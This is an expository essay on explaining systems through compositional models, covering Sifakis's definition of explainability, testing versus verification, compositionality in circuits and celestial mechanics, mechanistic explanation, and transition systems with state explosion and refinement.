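# Explaining systems through compositional models, and what such explanations contribute to safety arguments

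## What it means to explain a system by a model

A system has model-based explainability if people can describe its behavior with a model and then reason about that behavior. A model here is a mathematical description of how a system behaves, from which one can derive consequences. Bridges, lifts, thermostats and aircraft flight controllers have this property. A large neural network (a program that has learned its behavior from examples) that sorts photographs into cats and dogs so far lacks it for most of the questions one would want to ask, even if it sorts them accurately.

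An engineer who has a lift's control logic can work out whether the lift can ever move with its doors open, and the answer covers every ride. To check whether an image classifier will ever take a cat for a dog, the engineer can feed it photographs and count the mistakes, but ten thousand correct answers don't guarantee that the next one will be correct. Sifakis draws the same contrast in *A.M. Turing Award Oral History Interview with Joseph Sifakis* (Calude, 2019). He says that people trust a bridge because they have a theory that guarantees it will not collapse, while nobody can explain how a machine-learning system produces its knowledge.

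In his lecture slides *AI*, the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis (2023) calls a system explainable if some model describes its behavior and people can analyze that model and reason with it. He adds that scientists and engineers usually build such models by composition, deriving the behavior of the whole from that of its parts. The natural sciences use differential equations and statistical models for this, while digital engineering uses discrete models, made of separate states and the steps between them.

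Sifakis's career explains why his definition is strict. He shared the 2007 Turing Award with Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson for model checking, a method in which a program automatically checks a model of a system against a stated requirement. The Verimag laboratory, which he founded in 1993, worked with the companies that later became Airbus and Schneider Electric. He told Calude that firms putting software into aircraft and nuclear plants wanted guarantees, and that they had to convince an independent certification authority as well as themselves. An outsider must be able to check an explanation used for this purpose, but a passenger doesn't have to find it enlightening. Other researchers define an explanation by its effect on the person who receives it. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) covers one such approach.

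### Systems, states and properties

The basic vocabulary comes from the engineering of dependable computers. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a system as an entity that interacts with other entities, such as people, machines or the weather, which make up its environment. A system consists of interacting components, each of which is itself a system. The division stops where nobody can identify further structure or nobody is interested in it. A lift, for example, has a cabin, a motor, doors, sensors and a controller. The doors contain a motor and a latch, but an engineer studying the controller may treat them as a single component that is either open or shut.

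The state of a system is its condition at one moment. The lift's state consists of which floor it is at, whether it is moving, and whether its doors are open. Behavior is a sequence of states, and a run is a sequence that the system can go through from its starting state.

A property is a statement about a system's behavior that is either true or false. The most important kind here is the safety property, which *Testing System Intelligence* (Sifakis, 2023) defines as a guarantee that the running system never reaches certain "bad states". The engineer has to define these states by explicit conditions on the system's variables, such as "cabin moving and doors open". This is narrower than the everyday meaning of safety. Avižienis and colleagues use "safety" for the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings. Somebody has to translate that into a list of states, and later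 proofs don't cover any dangerous state missing from the list.

The classifier poses a problem before anyone looks inside the network. Nobody has a formula that is true of exactly the photographs that show cats, so a person has to judge the answers. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, calls a system "technical" if a mathematical condition fixes which outputs are correct for a given input. Chess programs are technical in this sense, but large language models aren't, because someone must interpret their inputs and outputs to judge an answer.

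### What the definition demands

Sifakis's sentence requires that a model exist, that it match the system, and that people be able to get answers from it. The slides only imply the second requirement, but Sifakis states it in *Testing System Intelligence*, where he writes that neural networks lack "explicit and faithful behavioral models". The three requirements are worth considering separately because a system can meet some of them and still give an engineer nothing to reason with.

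No model of this kind exists for a human population that receives a new vaccine. Biologists know a great deal about immune systems, but, as Sifakis points out, nobody can in practice obtain a detailed model of how a whole population behaves. Medical researchers instead run trials on carefully chosen samples. These trials can provide very good evidence of how often the vaccine works, but nobody can derive from that evidence what will happen in a particular person.

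A driving simulator is a model, but it may not match real driving. Waymo, the self-driving car company, announced in July 2019 that it had driven 10 billion miles in simulation. In *AI*, the slides of an earlier Vienna talk, Sifakis (2023) rejects this figure as an argument that the actual cars are safe. Someone would first have to relate simulated miles to real ones by showing that the simulation fairly represents the different kinds of road, traffic and weather. Sifakis objects that the match is unproven, not that it is false. That is enough to reject the safety argument, because a conclusion about the simulator applies to real cars only if the simulator matches real driving.

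Sifakis ran into the need for tractability himself as a young researcher in Grenoble, when he tried to model digital circuits the way engineers model machines. Machines obey differential equations. Circuits change in discrete steps, so he wrote difference equations over finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements. The smallest contains only 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. In this field, a gate that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 computes x + y, which is linear and easy to handle. An AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, computes xy, which is nonlinear, and nearly every useful circuit needs such gates. Sifakis told Calude that even the simplest logical systems are intrinsically nonlinear, that the equations are intractable, and that everybody gave up the approach.

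Those equations were accurate as a description, but people couldn't solve them. Model checking later had its great early success on the same kind of hardware. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), in *Model Checking*, attribute this to how easily engineers can generate exact finite-state models of such hardware. A program can then search the states, so nobody has to solve for them. Tractability therefore depends on the available methods as much as on the system, and a useless model may become usable a decade later.

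### Testing and verification

Testing and verification both aim to find out whether a system has a property. Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and observing what it does. Verification means reasoning about a model of the system to show that the property holds for all the behavior the model describes.

In Sifakis's testing framework, a generator supplies test cases, the system responds, and an "oracle" (a person or program that can tell right responses from wrong ones) gives a verdict. P(t, r) means that response r to test case t is acceptable. The system satisfies P if P(t, r) is true for *every* test case t and the response r it produces. A single failure refutes the claim that the system satisfies P, but a thousand passes do not establish it, because the claim also covers untested cases.

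Testing a system on every possible input is possible only when the inputs are finite and the system has no memory, so that its output depends only on the present input. Even then it is often impractical. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. For a system with memory, such as a lift controller, each test case is a sequence of inputs, and there is no limit to how long the sequence can be.

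Safety properties are claims about every run, so one failure refutes them, but no number of successful runs quite establishes them. A claim like "this lift can reach the fifth floor" is the opposite, because one ride establishes it and no number of failed attempts quite refutes it.

Reasoning can cover every run of a system because it works on the rules that generate the runs. Suppose a tiny model of the lift has doors that are open or shut and a cabin that is moving or still. It starts shut and still. The doors may open only while the cabin is still, and the cabin may start only while the doors are shut. From "shut and still" the lift can therefore go to "open and still" or "shut and moving", and from either of those it can only return to "shut and still". None of these steps leads to "open and moving", so the modeled lift never gets there, however long it runs and whatever buttons people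 press. Someone who tested the lift for a year would see only a finite part of its behavior and could not rule that state out by testing alone.

This conclusion is about the model, though. If a door sensor sticks in the real lift, the rule about shut doors no longer describes the lift, and the proof no longer applies to it. Clarke and colleagues therefore ask for a checkable relation between model and system, so that whatever holds of the model also holds of the system. For a program or a circuit diagram, people can often establish this relation by further reasoning. For steel and motors they have to measure, which is a form of testing and has the same limits.

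A table in Sifakis's *Testing System Intelligence* compares what tests can show about different systems. It rates the evidence for Newton's theory of the solar system as "conclusive", along with the evidence for the safety properties of a flight controller. Here Sifakis seems to overlook his own rule that surviving tests leaves a universal claim unrefuted, not proven. Astronomers did find a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not account for. The rating is better read as a comparison. Passing tests is much stronger evidence when a mathematical model guides them than when the tester has only inputs and outputs to go on.

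A model also improves testing. Engineers who can see a program's structure can measure what share of its lines or branches their tests exercise. They can also sort inputs into groups that should behave alike and test one from each. Testers of neural networks have no comparable measure of coverage, and they can't rely on such groups, because a change to an image too small for a person to notice can change the network's answer. A pass on one image is therefore weak evidence about a nearly identical one. Sifakis concludes that engineers can currently refute behavioral properties of neural networks but cannot prove them.

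### Explainable for which question

The tiny model completely settles the question about the doors, but it can't be used to work out the lift's electricity consumption because it contains no masses, speeds or motor currents. It also has no clock, so it can't be used to work out how quickly the doors shut. An engineer interested in energy would build a different model of the same lift, which would include the weight of the cabin and its counterweight and could leave out most of the door logic. Asking whether the lift is explainable is therefore incomplete without specifying the property and the level of detail.

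Models of real engineered systems are uneven in the same way. Clarke and colleagues reported in 2009 that exact models of hardware were fairly easy to generate, and that tractable models of software were achievable once the programming language had a precisely defined meaning. Nobody knew how to build faithful models of hardware and software running together at the same level of detail, because timing, memory and energy were hard to model. An engineer with a sound model of a controller's logic might therefore still have to test a physical prototype to find out whether the commands would arrive in time.

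Putting everything into one model makes it harder to analyze, because each additional yes-or-no variable can double the number of combined states, even if it is irrelevant to the question. Engineers therefore include only the detail they need to answer the question.

The same qualification applies to the image classifier. If its last step always picks the higher-scoring of two labels, anyone can prove that it will never answer "horse". If it passes every photograph through the same series of layers, anyone can also calculate in advance how many multiplications an answer takes. The classifier is perfectly explainable with respect to those properties, but the difficulty is with the properties people would want guaranteed, such as whether a network of the same kind in a car will ever fail to recognize a pedestrian.

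## How science builds a model of a whole from models of its parts

An engineer can calculate a lift's electricity consumption from separate laws for the motor, the cabin and its counterweight, and friction in the rails, together with a description of how these parts act on each other. This works only if the parts and the rule that connects them determine how the whole behaves, a property called compositionality.

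### The equation behind the method

For two parts, compositionality is an equation:

behavior(connect(A, B)) = combine(behavior(A), behavior(B))

A and B are systems, such as a battery and a resistor. "Connect" is an operation on the systems themselves, such as joining their terminals with wire, that produces a new system. "Behavior" maps a system to a mathematical description of what it can do, and "Combine" calculates a third description from two others. The left side of the equation is the description of the whole after it is built, and the right side is a description calculated from separate descriptions of the parts. The equation holds if the two sides are always equal.

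A description of a part must cover more than what the part does by itself. An unconnected resistor carries no current, and neither does an unconnected battery, but those two facts aren't enough to calculate what happens when they are connected. *Generativity and Interactional Effects* (Adam and Dahleh, 2019) describes a solution that goes back to the control theorist Jan Willems, who defined a system's behavior as the set of all outcomes its laws allow. Connecting two systems leaves only the outcomes that both allow, which is the intersection of their sets. A 1,000-ohm resistor allows 1 volt with 1 milliamp, 2 volts with 2 milliamps, and so on. An ideal 5-volt battery allows any current, but only at 5 volts. The only outcome both allow is 5 volts with 5 milliamps, so connecting them produces a 5-milliamp current.

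The equation can hold only if A obeys the same law after B is added, because we work out behavior(A) without knowing about B. The battery changes the current through the resistor from 0 to 5 milliamps, but it doesn't change the relation between the resistor's voltage and its current. If it did, the description would have to include the battery's influence from the start.

The right-hand side uses only the descriptions of the parts, so two parts with the same behavior are interchangeable in any larger system. Baez and Fong (2015), in *A Compositional Framework for Passive Linear Networks*, proved this kind of compositionality for circuits of ideal resistors, coils and capacitors. Their map keeps only the relation between the potentials and currents at a circuit's terminals, so it gives the same result for two 1-ohm resistors in series as for a single 2-ohm resistor.

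Their method of combining uses the fact that currents in such a resistor circuit settle so as to give off the least heat. Suppose the outer ends of the two 1-ohm resistors sit at 0 and 2 volts and the joint between them at x volts. Together they give off x² + (2 − x)² watts, which is smallest at x = 1, where it equals 2 watts. A single 2-ohm resistor across 2 volts also gives off 2²/2 = 2 watts. Once x has been found, the joint can be left out of the model.

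### One circuit worked through

Take a battery with voltage V, a resistor with resistance R and a capacitor with capacitance C, all in one loop. A capacitor is a pair of plates that stores electric charge. It starts empty, and someone closes a switch. Each part has a law, and Kirchhoff's two laws describe the connection:

- Resistor (Ohm's law): i = v_R / R, where i is the current and v_R the voltage across the resistor.
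- Capacitor: i = C dv/dt, where v is the voltage across the capacitor. The current is proportional to how fast that voltage changes.
- Kirchhoff's current law: whatever flows into a joint flows out of it, so the resistor and the capacitor carry the same current.
- Kirchhoff's voltage law: the voltages around the loop balance, so V = v_R + v.

The voltage law gives v_R = V − v, so the current through the resistor is (V − v)/R. The capacitor carries the same current, which gives

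C dv/dt = (V − v)/R

To solve this, let u = V − v be the gap that the capacitor still has to close. Then du/dt = −u/(RC), so the gap shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size. Such a quantity decays exponentially, and since the gap is V at the start, u = V e^(−t/RC). The voltage across the capacitor is therefore

v = V (1 − e^(−t/RC))

With R = 1 kΩ and C = 1 µF, the product RC is 1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.001 seconds. After 1 millisecond the exponent is −1, and the capacitor has reached 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the battery's voltage. After 5 milliseconds it has reached more than 99%.

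Neither part alone determines this millisecond. Time doesn't appear in the resistor's law, and an ideal capacitor on its own holds its voltage forever. *A model of interaction semantics* (2020) calls a property "emergent" when it arises from other properties of the parts, unlike mass, which the parts already have and which adds up. Its example is a circuit of a coil with inductance L and a capacitor with capacitance C, which naturally oscillates at the frequency 1/(2π√(LC)), though neither part has such a frequency on its own. A property that is emergent in this sense can still be explained by deriving it from the properties of the parts.

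### A good model that cannot forecast

A gravitational system, like a circuit, can be modelled from its parts. In Newton's theory, any two bodies attract each other with a force G m₁m₂/r², where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Jupiter's pull on the Earth at a given distance is the same whether or not Saturn exists, so an astronomer can find the total force on the Earth by adding up the separate pulls, taking account of their directions. Adding a planet to the model means adding one term to the equation of every existing body and writing one new equation for the planet.

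These equations have an exact solution for two bodies, in which each planet would follow a fixed ellipse. For three bodies they have no general closed-form solution, meaning no standard formula that gives the positions at any time from any starting conditions. Laskar (2012), in *Is the Solar System stable?*, credits the underlying result to Henri Poincaré in the late 19th century. The total momentum still never changes, however many bodies there are, because the two bodies in each pair pull on each other equally and in opposite directions. But predicting where the Earth will be requires advancing the equations in small steps on a computer.

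That works well for a while, but the solar system is chaotic, so small errors grow exponentially. The Lyapunov time is the time in which a small error grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. *Formation of stable exoplanetary systems around pulsars by capture* (2026) gives it as about 5 million years for the inner planets. As a rough illustration, an error of 1 kilometer today would grow to 22,000 kilometers after 50 million years. After 100 million years, the same arithmetic gives 485 million kilometers, which is wider than the Earth's orbit, so the calculation can no longer predict where on that orbit the Earth will be. Measuring the starting positions a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 35 million years.

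Zeebe and Hernandez (2025), in *No influence of passing stars on paleoclimate reconstructions*, put the limit of reliable orbital predictions at about 50 million years, unless evidence from rocks narrows the possibilities. Kaib and Raymond (2024), in *Passing Stars as an Important Driver of Paleoclimate*, put it at about 70 million years for chaos among the eight planets alone, and about 10 million years less when close encounters between large asteroids are included. These limits are all between 1% and 2% of the Solar System's age of 4.5 billion years. Beyond them, astronomers run many simulations with slightly different starting conditions and report how often each outcome occurs. *Terminal instability of the Solar System triggered by stochastic solar mass loss* (2026) puts the chance that Mercury's orbit will become unstable in the Sun's lifetime at about 1%.

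The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon wrote in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that "an in-principle reductionist may be at the same time a pragmatic holist". On this view, the parts and their interactions determine everything about the whole, but it can still be very hard to work out what follows from them.

### Where composition breaks down or needs correcting

Unlike chaos, some problems affect the equation that relates the parts to the whole. The simplest comes from leaving too much out of a part's description. Suppose someone describes the charging circuit as "a box whose output reaches 63% of V after 1 millisecond" and then attaches a second 1 kΩ resistor across the capacitor. Some of the current now bypasses the capacitor, and the equation becomes C dv/dt = (V − v)/R − v/R. The voltage levels off at half of V, and after 1 millisecond it has reached 43% of V instead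 of 63%. Engineers call this effect loading. The original resistor and capacitor still obey their laws, but the description was true only when nothing was attached to the box. An engineer who had recorded the relation between the box's output voltage and output current could have calculated the new result without knowing what was inside.

Sometimes a part follows a different law when another part is nearby. When two coils sit side by side, the changing magnetic field of each induces a voltage in the other, even though no wire joins them. The law of a single coil, v = L di/dt, then needs an extra term for the changing current in the other coil. Engineers therefore treat the pair as one component, a transformer. Baez and Fong leave transformers out of their framework, which covers only components with one input and one output.

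In other cases, we can combine the parts but can't work out an observation of the whole from the same observations of the parts. *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (Fong and Spivak, 2018) illustrates this with three points, which can be thought of as sites on a power grid. If one company's lines connect site 1 to site 2 and another's connect site 2 to site 3, each company can truthfully report that its own lines don't connect site 1 to site 3. The combined grid does connect them, through site 2, but nobody could work this out from the two reports. They could if each company also reported its connections to site 2.

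Adam and Dahleh call such surprises "generative effects" and trace them to the choice of what to observe. One of their examples is a model of contagion on three linked nodes. Each node has a threshold and turns black when at least that many of its neighbors are black. Joining two systems means keeping the lower threshold at each node. In one system every node has threshold 1, so all of them stay white. In another the left node has threshold 0, so it turns black, but the other two stay white. The joined system ends with all three nodes black, because the left node turns black and the other two now need only one black neighbor. The fact that neither part causes much trouble by itself is therefore poor evidence about the whole, unless we also know the conditions under which each part would pass trouble on.

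Finally, the laws of ideal parts hold only within limits. Ohm's law gives a current of 0.1 amps for a 1 kΩ resistor across 100 volts, which means 10 watts of heat. A common quarter-watt resistor would burn out, and the law would stop describing it. Simon's example is the perfect gas, whose molecules do not interact. This model approximates real gases that are not too dense, but a denser gas needs a model with weak forces between the molecules.

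Astronomers recently had to make a correction of this kind. Kaib and Raymond simulated the effect of passing stars on the planets' orbits. They found that if one star had passed exceptionally close 2.8 million years ago, reconstructions of the Earth's orbit from before about 50 million years ago would change. Zeebe and Hernandez objected that this model left out the Moon and the slight flattening of the Sun. They added both, ran more than 400 simulations and found no influence of passing stars over the past 56 million years. Even the exceptionally close passage made no discernible difference over the past 70 million years. Both teams used the same law of gravity, and Zeebe and Hernandez attribute the different results to the different models of the bodies.

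### Why so many systems can be taken apart

Everything in a building affects everything else in it, if only by warming it slightly. Simon explains why scientists can usually ignore most of these effects. He calls a system nearly decomposable if interactions within its parts are much stronger than interactions between them.

His example is a building with perfect outside insulation. Its rooms have walls that insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. A few hours later the cubicles in any one room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at almost one temperature. One can write the rates of heat flow between cubicles as a table, with large numbers for pairs that share a partition and small numbers or zeros for all other pairs. Simon cites a proof that any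 system with such a table has two properties:

- Over short periods, each part behaves approximately as if the others weren't there.
- Over long periods, each part depends on the others only through aggregates, such as a room's average temperature.

After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is therefore enough. In a nearly decomposable system, the equation for compositionality holds approximately, with an error that depends on the strength of the links between the parts.

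Simon also asked why such systems should be common, since very few of all possible tables of interactions have this pattern. Part of his answer is a parable about two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus has to finish a watch in one go, because an unfinished watch falls apart whenever the phone interrupts him. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, then joins ten of these into a larger unit, and so on. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption with each part added, Simon estimates that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. An exact calculation on the same assumptions gives closer to 2,000, but this still supports his argument that structures mostly have time to form only if they have stable intermediate stages. Simon warned against taking his numbers seriously as a model of evolution.

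Another reason comes from physics. Strong forces tend to act mostly within parts, leaving weaker ones to act between them. Once hydrogen and oxygen have joined into water, only much weaker forces act between the molecules. Electrical forces are far stronger than gravity, but positive and negative charges cancel within ordinary matter, so gravity dominates between planets. An astronomer can therefore begin by treating a whole planet as one body.

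Simon suggested that this may partly reflect where people look, since any important complex systems without such a structure may largely escape our observation and understanding. Engineers have an easier time because they can choose parts that follow the same laws when combined. Sifakis (2012) notes in *Rigorous System Design* that electrical engineers build circuits from a few types of element that behave predictably, while computing has no comparable theory for composing its components.

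### Mechanistic explanation and its critics

Philosophers of science call this practice mechanistic explanation and have studied it mostly through cases from biology. *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, collects the main definitions. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver wrote in 2000 that a mechanism consists of entities and activities organized so that they regularly bring about a change from a starting condition to a finishing one. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen defined it in 2005 as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, their operations and their organization. Both definitions include organization, which distinguishes a mechanism from a heap, whose properties are just the sums of its parts' properties.

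Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes how scientists find mechanisms. In decomposition, they split a system into parts and its behavior into simpler operations. In localization, they match the operations to the parts. Sometimes they also recompose the system, building a model from the parts to see how these could produce the whole behavior. For example, to explain how a cell makes proteins, biologists split the task into copying a stretch of DNA into RNA and assembling a protein from the RNA. They then traced the copying to an enzyme and the assembly to ribosomes.

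Mechanists want a model to describe a system's actual parts, which an engineer may not need. An engineer can model the two 1-ohm resistors as the 2-ohm resistor and always predict the current and voltage at the terminals correctly, but a mechanist would call this a false account of what is inside the circuit. *Mechanisms in Science* distinguishes models of how something could possibly work from models of how it actually works, or near enough for the purpose. Both kinds can fit the system's inputs and outputs well, so biologists also intervene on the parts to tell them apart.

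Silberstein and Chemero (2013), in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, doubt that this approach covers everything. They argue that localization and decomposition define mechanistic explanation, and that some explanations in systems neuroscience, which studies large networks of nerve cells, violate both. Mechanists must then either broaden their concept of mechanistic explanation or admit counterexamples. A follow-up, *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences 2.0*, attributes the failure of these strategies to the influence of context and to constraints that act on the whole system. A brain area might, for instance, respond to the same signal differently during sleep and during a hunt because of activity elsewhere in the brain. Researchers who studied the area in isolation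 would then learn a law that it doesn't follow in the living animal.

*Getting over Atomism* replies that such critics are wrong to infer from context-sensitivity, dynamic interaction and dependence on a network that nobody can decompose the system by function. *Mechanisms in Science* adds that mechanisms can contain feedback loops, that their parts may be spread out in space, and that localization is a rule of thumb that scientists sometimes have to abandon.

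The charging circuit partly supports the reply. The current into the capacitor at any moment depends on everything else in the loop, but the capacitor's law doesn't. A system can therefore be decomposed even if a part's behavior depends on its context, provided that someone can write a fixed law for that part with the context as an input. For the imagined brain area, that law might need the states of thousands of other areas as inputs. It could be nearly as complicated as the brain itself, and then splitting the brain up would help the researcher very little.

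The reply also has a drawback, because the broad definition of a mechanism that many philosophers now accept doesn't require the parts to be separable, or even nearly so. A biologist can therefore identify a mechanism in this sense and still have nothing to put on the right-hand side of the equation. Rabiza recommends the mechanistic strategy for trained neural networks too, but its usefulness for calculation there depends on whether researchers can find parts that keep their laws.

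## Digital systems as compositions of discrete transition systems

The parts of a digital system also have laws, but in a different form from Ohm's or Newton's. A digital part moves in steps between discrete states, so its law is a list of the steps it can take.

### States and steps

A transition system is a triple (S, I, →), where S is a set of states, I is the set of states in which the system can start, and → is a set of pairs of states, called steps. We write s → t when the system can go from s to t in one step.

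In the tiny lift model, S has four states, I contains only "shut and still", and → contains four steps, which lead from that state to "open and still" or "shut and moving" and back. A state is reachable if some run passes through it, so three of the lift's four states are reachable.

From "shut and still" the lift can do two different things, and the triple doesn't determine which. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism. It differs from chance because the model gives no likelihoods for the alternatives, as Baier and Katoen (2008) point out in *Principles of Model Checking*. Nondeterminism lets an engineer leave out whatever decides between the alternatives, such as the passengers and their reasons for pressing buttons. Tripakis (2019), in *Transition systems*, describes it as a way to avoid having to model everything. But a proof about the lift then has to cover every sequence of choices,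 including ones that no passenger would ever make.

The definition is general enough to cover programs, circuits, and even a language model, if we take the text so far as its state.

### Connecting two systems

To connect transition systems, engineers give each step a name, or label. Two systems A and B can then run side by side, which computer scientists call parallel composition. A combined state is a pair (a, b), with a from A and b from B, and the whole can start in any pair of starting states. It takes steps by two rules:

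- Own steps: if A can go from a to a′ by a step whose label B doesn't have, the whole can go from (a, b) to (a′, b), and B stays where it is. The same goes for B's own steps.
- Joint steps: if A can go from a to a′ and B can go from b to b′ by steps with the same label, the whole can go from (a, b) to (a′, b′). Neither system can take a step with a shared label alone, so if one isn't ready, the other has to wait.

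These rules are the "combine" in the equation for compositionality, since they use only the steps of A and the steps of B. The equation holds by definition for the models but is less certain for the machines. Slides from RWTH Aachen's *Parallelism and communication* pair a real parallel system, made of programs P₁ to Pₙ, with a composed model, made of transition systems T₁ to Tₙ, and the two have to match. They won't match if the programs affect each other in a way that no shared label represents, such as by writing to the same memory, just as the two coils affect each other without a wire between them.

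Connecting systems by these rules can only remove possible behaviors. In any run of the whole system, each part goes through states that it could also have gone through in a run of its own. In Adam and Dahleh's contagion example, by contrast, joining two systems lowered the nodes' thresholds, which allowed them to take new steps.

A part can lose so many possibilities, however, that the whole gets stuck. Baier and Katoen describe a drinks machine that accepts a coin and then moves internally to a state where it can deliver only soda or to one where it can deliver only beer. If we connect it to a customer who takes only beer and it moves to the soda state, they are deadlocked because neither can take another step. A slightly different machine makes no internal move and offers both drinks until the customer takes one. It never gets stuck with this customer, although both machines allow the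 same sequences of coins and drinks. A list of those sequences is therefore not enough to predict deadlocks, just as "63% after 1 millisecond" was not enough to describe the charging circuit.

### Two trains and one track

Two trains share a stretch of single track. Each train is away, waiting, or on the section, and a controller is free or busy. At first both trains are away and the controller is free. The steps are:

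- Request: a train goes from away to waiting. This is the train's own step.
- Enter: a train goes from waiting to on the section while the controller goes from free to busy. This is a joint step.
- Leave: a train goes from on the section to away while the controller goes from busy to free. This is also a joint step.

There are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combined states. Starting from the initial state and following every possible step, we reach only eight of them:

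| State | Train 1 | Train 2 | Controller | Next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | away | away | free | 2, 3 |
| 2 | waiting | away | free | 4, 5 |
| 3 | away | waiting | free | 4, 7 |
| 4 | waiting | waiting | free | 6, 8 |
| 5 | on section | away | busy | 1, 6 |
| 6 | on section | waiting | busy | 3 |
| 7 | away | on section | busy | 1, 8 |
| 8 | waiting | on section | busy | 2 |

The other ten states are unreachable because a train enters or leaves the section only in a joint step with the controller, so the controller is busy exactly when a train is on the section. Of these ten, four have a busy controller and an empty section, four have a free controller and one train on the section, and two have both trains on the section. The table therefore rules out a collision between two trains, and a short proof rules one out for any number of trains without a table.

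The controller doesn't record which train is on the section. It doesn't need to, because only that train can take the leaving step.

No single part of the model ensures that the trains exclude each other. A train's own model lets it enter whenever it is waiting, and the controller's model doesn't include positions. Sifakis uses mutual exclusion as his example of a property that cannot be inferred from the properties of the individual tasks. It is emergent in the same sense as the frequency of the coil and capacitor. He therefore criticizes development methods in which engineers prove each component correct against its own requirements and conclude that the whole is correct.

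### State explosion

With n trains there are 2·3ⁿ combined states. If the controller is free, each train is away or waiting, which gives 2ⁿ reachable states. If the controller is busy, one of the n trains is on the section and each of the others is away or waiting, which gives n·2ⁿ⁻¹ more. The total is 2ⁿ + n·2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 8 for two trains. For 20 trains, about 11.5 million of the about 7.0 billion combined states are reachable.

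An engineer describes this railway with 20 copies of a three-state train and one two-state controller, or 62 states in all. Composition keeps the description small, but the behavior it describes grows exponentially, a problem called state explosion. Clarke and colleagues note that n processes with m states each can have mⁿ combined states, and that no method can avoid the problem in the worst case.

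They also estimated in 2009 that a program that stores states one by one might cope with about a million. Our railway has 589,824 reachable states with 16 trains and 1,245,184 with 17, so it passes that limit with the 17th train. Today's computers have far more memory, but a thousand times as much would raise the limit to a billion states, which is enough for only 26 trains.

Real hardware has far more states. *State explosion* (Tripakis, 2019) puts the smallest and fastest cache (a store for recently used data) in an Intel Core i7 processor at about 512,000 bits per core. That gives about 2⁵¹²⁰⁰⁰ states, a number with more than 154,000 digits.

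The number of states is still a poor guide to how hard a system is to analyze. Baier and Katoen mention that researchers successfully checked a model of a train with 1,421 state machines and 10⁴⁷⁶ combined states. The machines averaged only a little over two states each, and the total is so large because there are so many machines. Clarke and colleagues point out that a model with many similar parts may allow an exponential reduction in the number of states. If it doesn't matter which train is which, we can describe our railway by the number of waiting trains and whether the section is occupied. With 20 trains that leaves 41 cases, because 0 to 20 trains can be waiting when the section is empty and 0 to 19 when it isn't.

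### From voltages to programs

A wire in a chip has a voltage, which can take any value within a range and changes gradually. Designers use noise margins and clocks to make wires behave as if they were always in one of two discrete states, 0 or 1.

In TTL, a family of 5-volt chips, a gate that outputs 0 must keep its voltage at or below 0.4 volts, while a gate that reads the wire must accept anything up to 0.8 volts as 0. Interference can therefore add 0.4 volts without changing the bit. For a 1, the output must be at least 2.4 volts and the reading gate must accept anything from 2.0 volts upward, so the margin is again 0.4 volts. Each gate also produces its own voltage within the output limits, so small disturbances don't accumulate along a chain of gates.

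While a gate is switching, its output passes through values between 0 and 1, and different signals arrive at different times. Registers, the circuits that store bits, therefore copy their inputs only when a clock ticks. Designers make the time between ticks longer than the slowest signal needs to settle. If that signal takes 0.8 nanoseconds, a clock that ticks every nanosecond leaves 0.2 nanoseconds to spare. At each tick the chip then has a definite pattern of bits, and a model can ignore what happens in between. But a signal from outside the chip, such as a passenger's button, can change just as a register copies it, and the register may then hover between 0 and 1 for a while. Designers pass such signals through two or more registers in a row, which makes errors extremely rare but not impossible.

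Once voltages behave like bits, engineers can build one transition system on top of another. Sifakis lists the levels from transistors, gates and integrated circuits through the instruction set to whole networks. A circuit's state consists of the bits in its registers and at its inputs. The circuit takes one step per clock tick, and its gates determine how its bits change. The instruction set is the set of operations that programmers can use on a processor. At this level, the state consists of the memory and the registers that programs can use, and each instruction is a step. A program's state consists of its variables' values and the current place in the code, and each step typically executes one statement.

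A circuit with two registers, b₁ and b₀, shows how two levels of description are related. At every tick, b₀ flips, and b₁ becomes 1 if exactly one of the old b₁ and b₀ was 1, and 0 otherwise. From 00 the registers go to 01, 10, 11 and back to 00. If we read the two bits as the number 2b₁ + b₀, this sequence is 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0 again. The circuit therefore implements a counter, whose transition system has these four numbers as its states and can be described without reference to gates.

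### Refinement

The circuit refines the counter. A detailed model refines a simpler one if every run of the detailed model becomes a run of the simpler one when we translate the states and skip the steps that the simpler model doesn't show. Clarke and colleagues call the simpler model an abstraction of the detailed one, and give conditions that can be checked step by step. A function translates each detailed state into a simple state. It must translate the starting state into the starting state, and for every detailed step from s to t, the simple model must have a step from the translation of s to the translation of t. Each state and its translation must also agree on the facts that matter to the engineer, such as whether a door is open. The counter has only four steps to check. A processor often needs several ticks for one instruction, so the upper-level model also needs idle steps, in which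 the instruction-set state stays the same.

Refinement fails if the programmer's model treats the count as an ordinary whole number. Adding 1 to a whole number always makes it larger, but the circuit goes from 3 to 0. Processor arithmetic wraps around in the same way at larger numbers, which is a familiar source of bugs.

Sifakis requires more than matching runs, because a system that never does anything would match almost every model. He also requires that the refined system be free of deadlocks if the original is, and that the refinement still hold when the system becomes part of a larger one.

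The last condition is hard to meet. A train and a distant controller can't take a step at exactly the same instant, so an engineer has to replace their joint step with messages. Sifakis's scheme splits the joint step into four. One side starts, the other receives the message and then acknowledges it, and the first side completes the step. Only the completion counts as the original step. The scheme works for one train and one controller.

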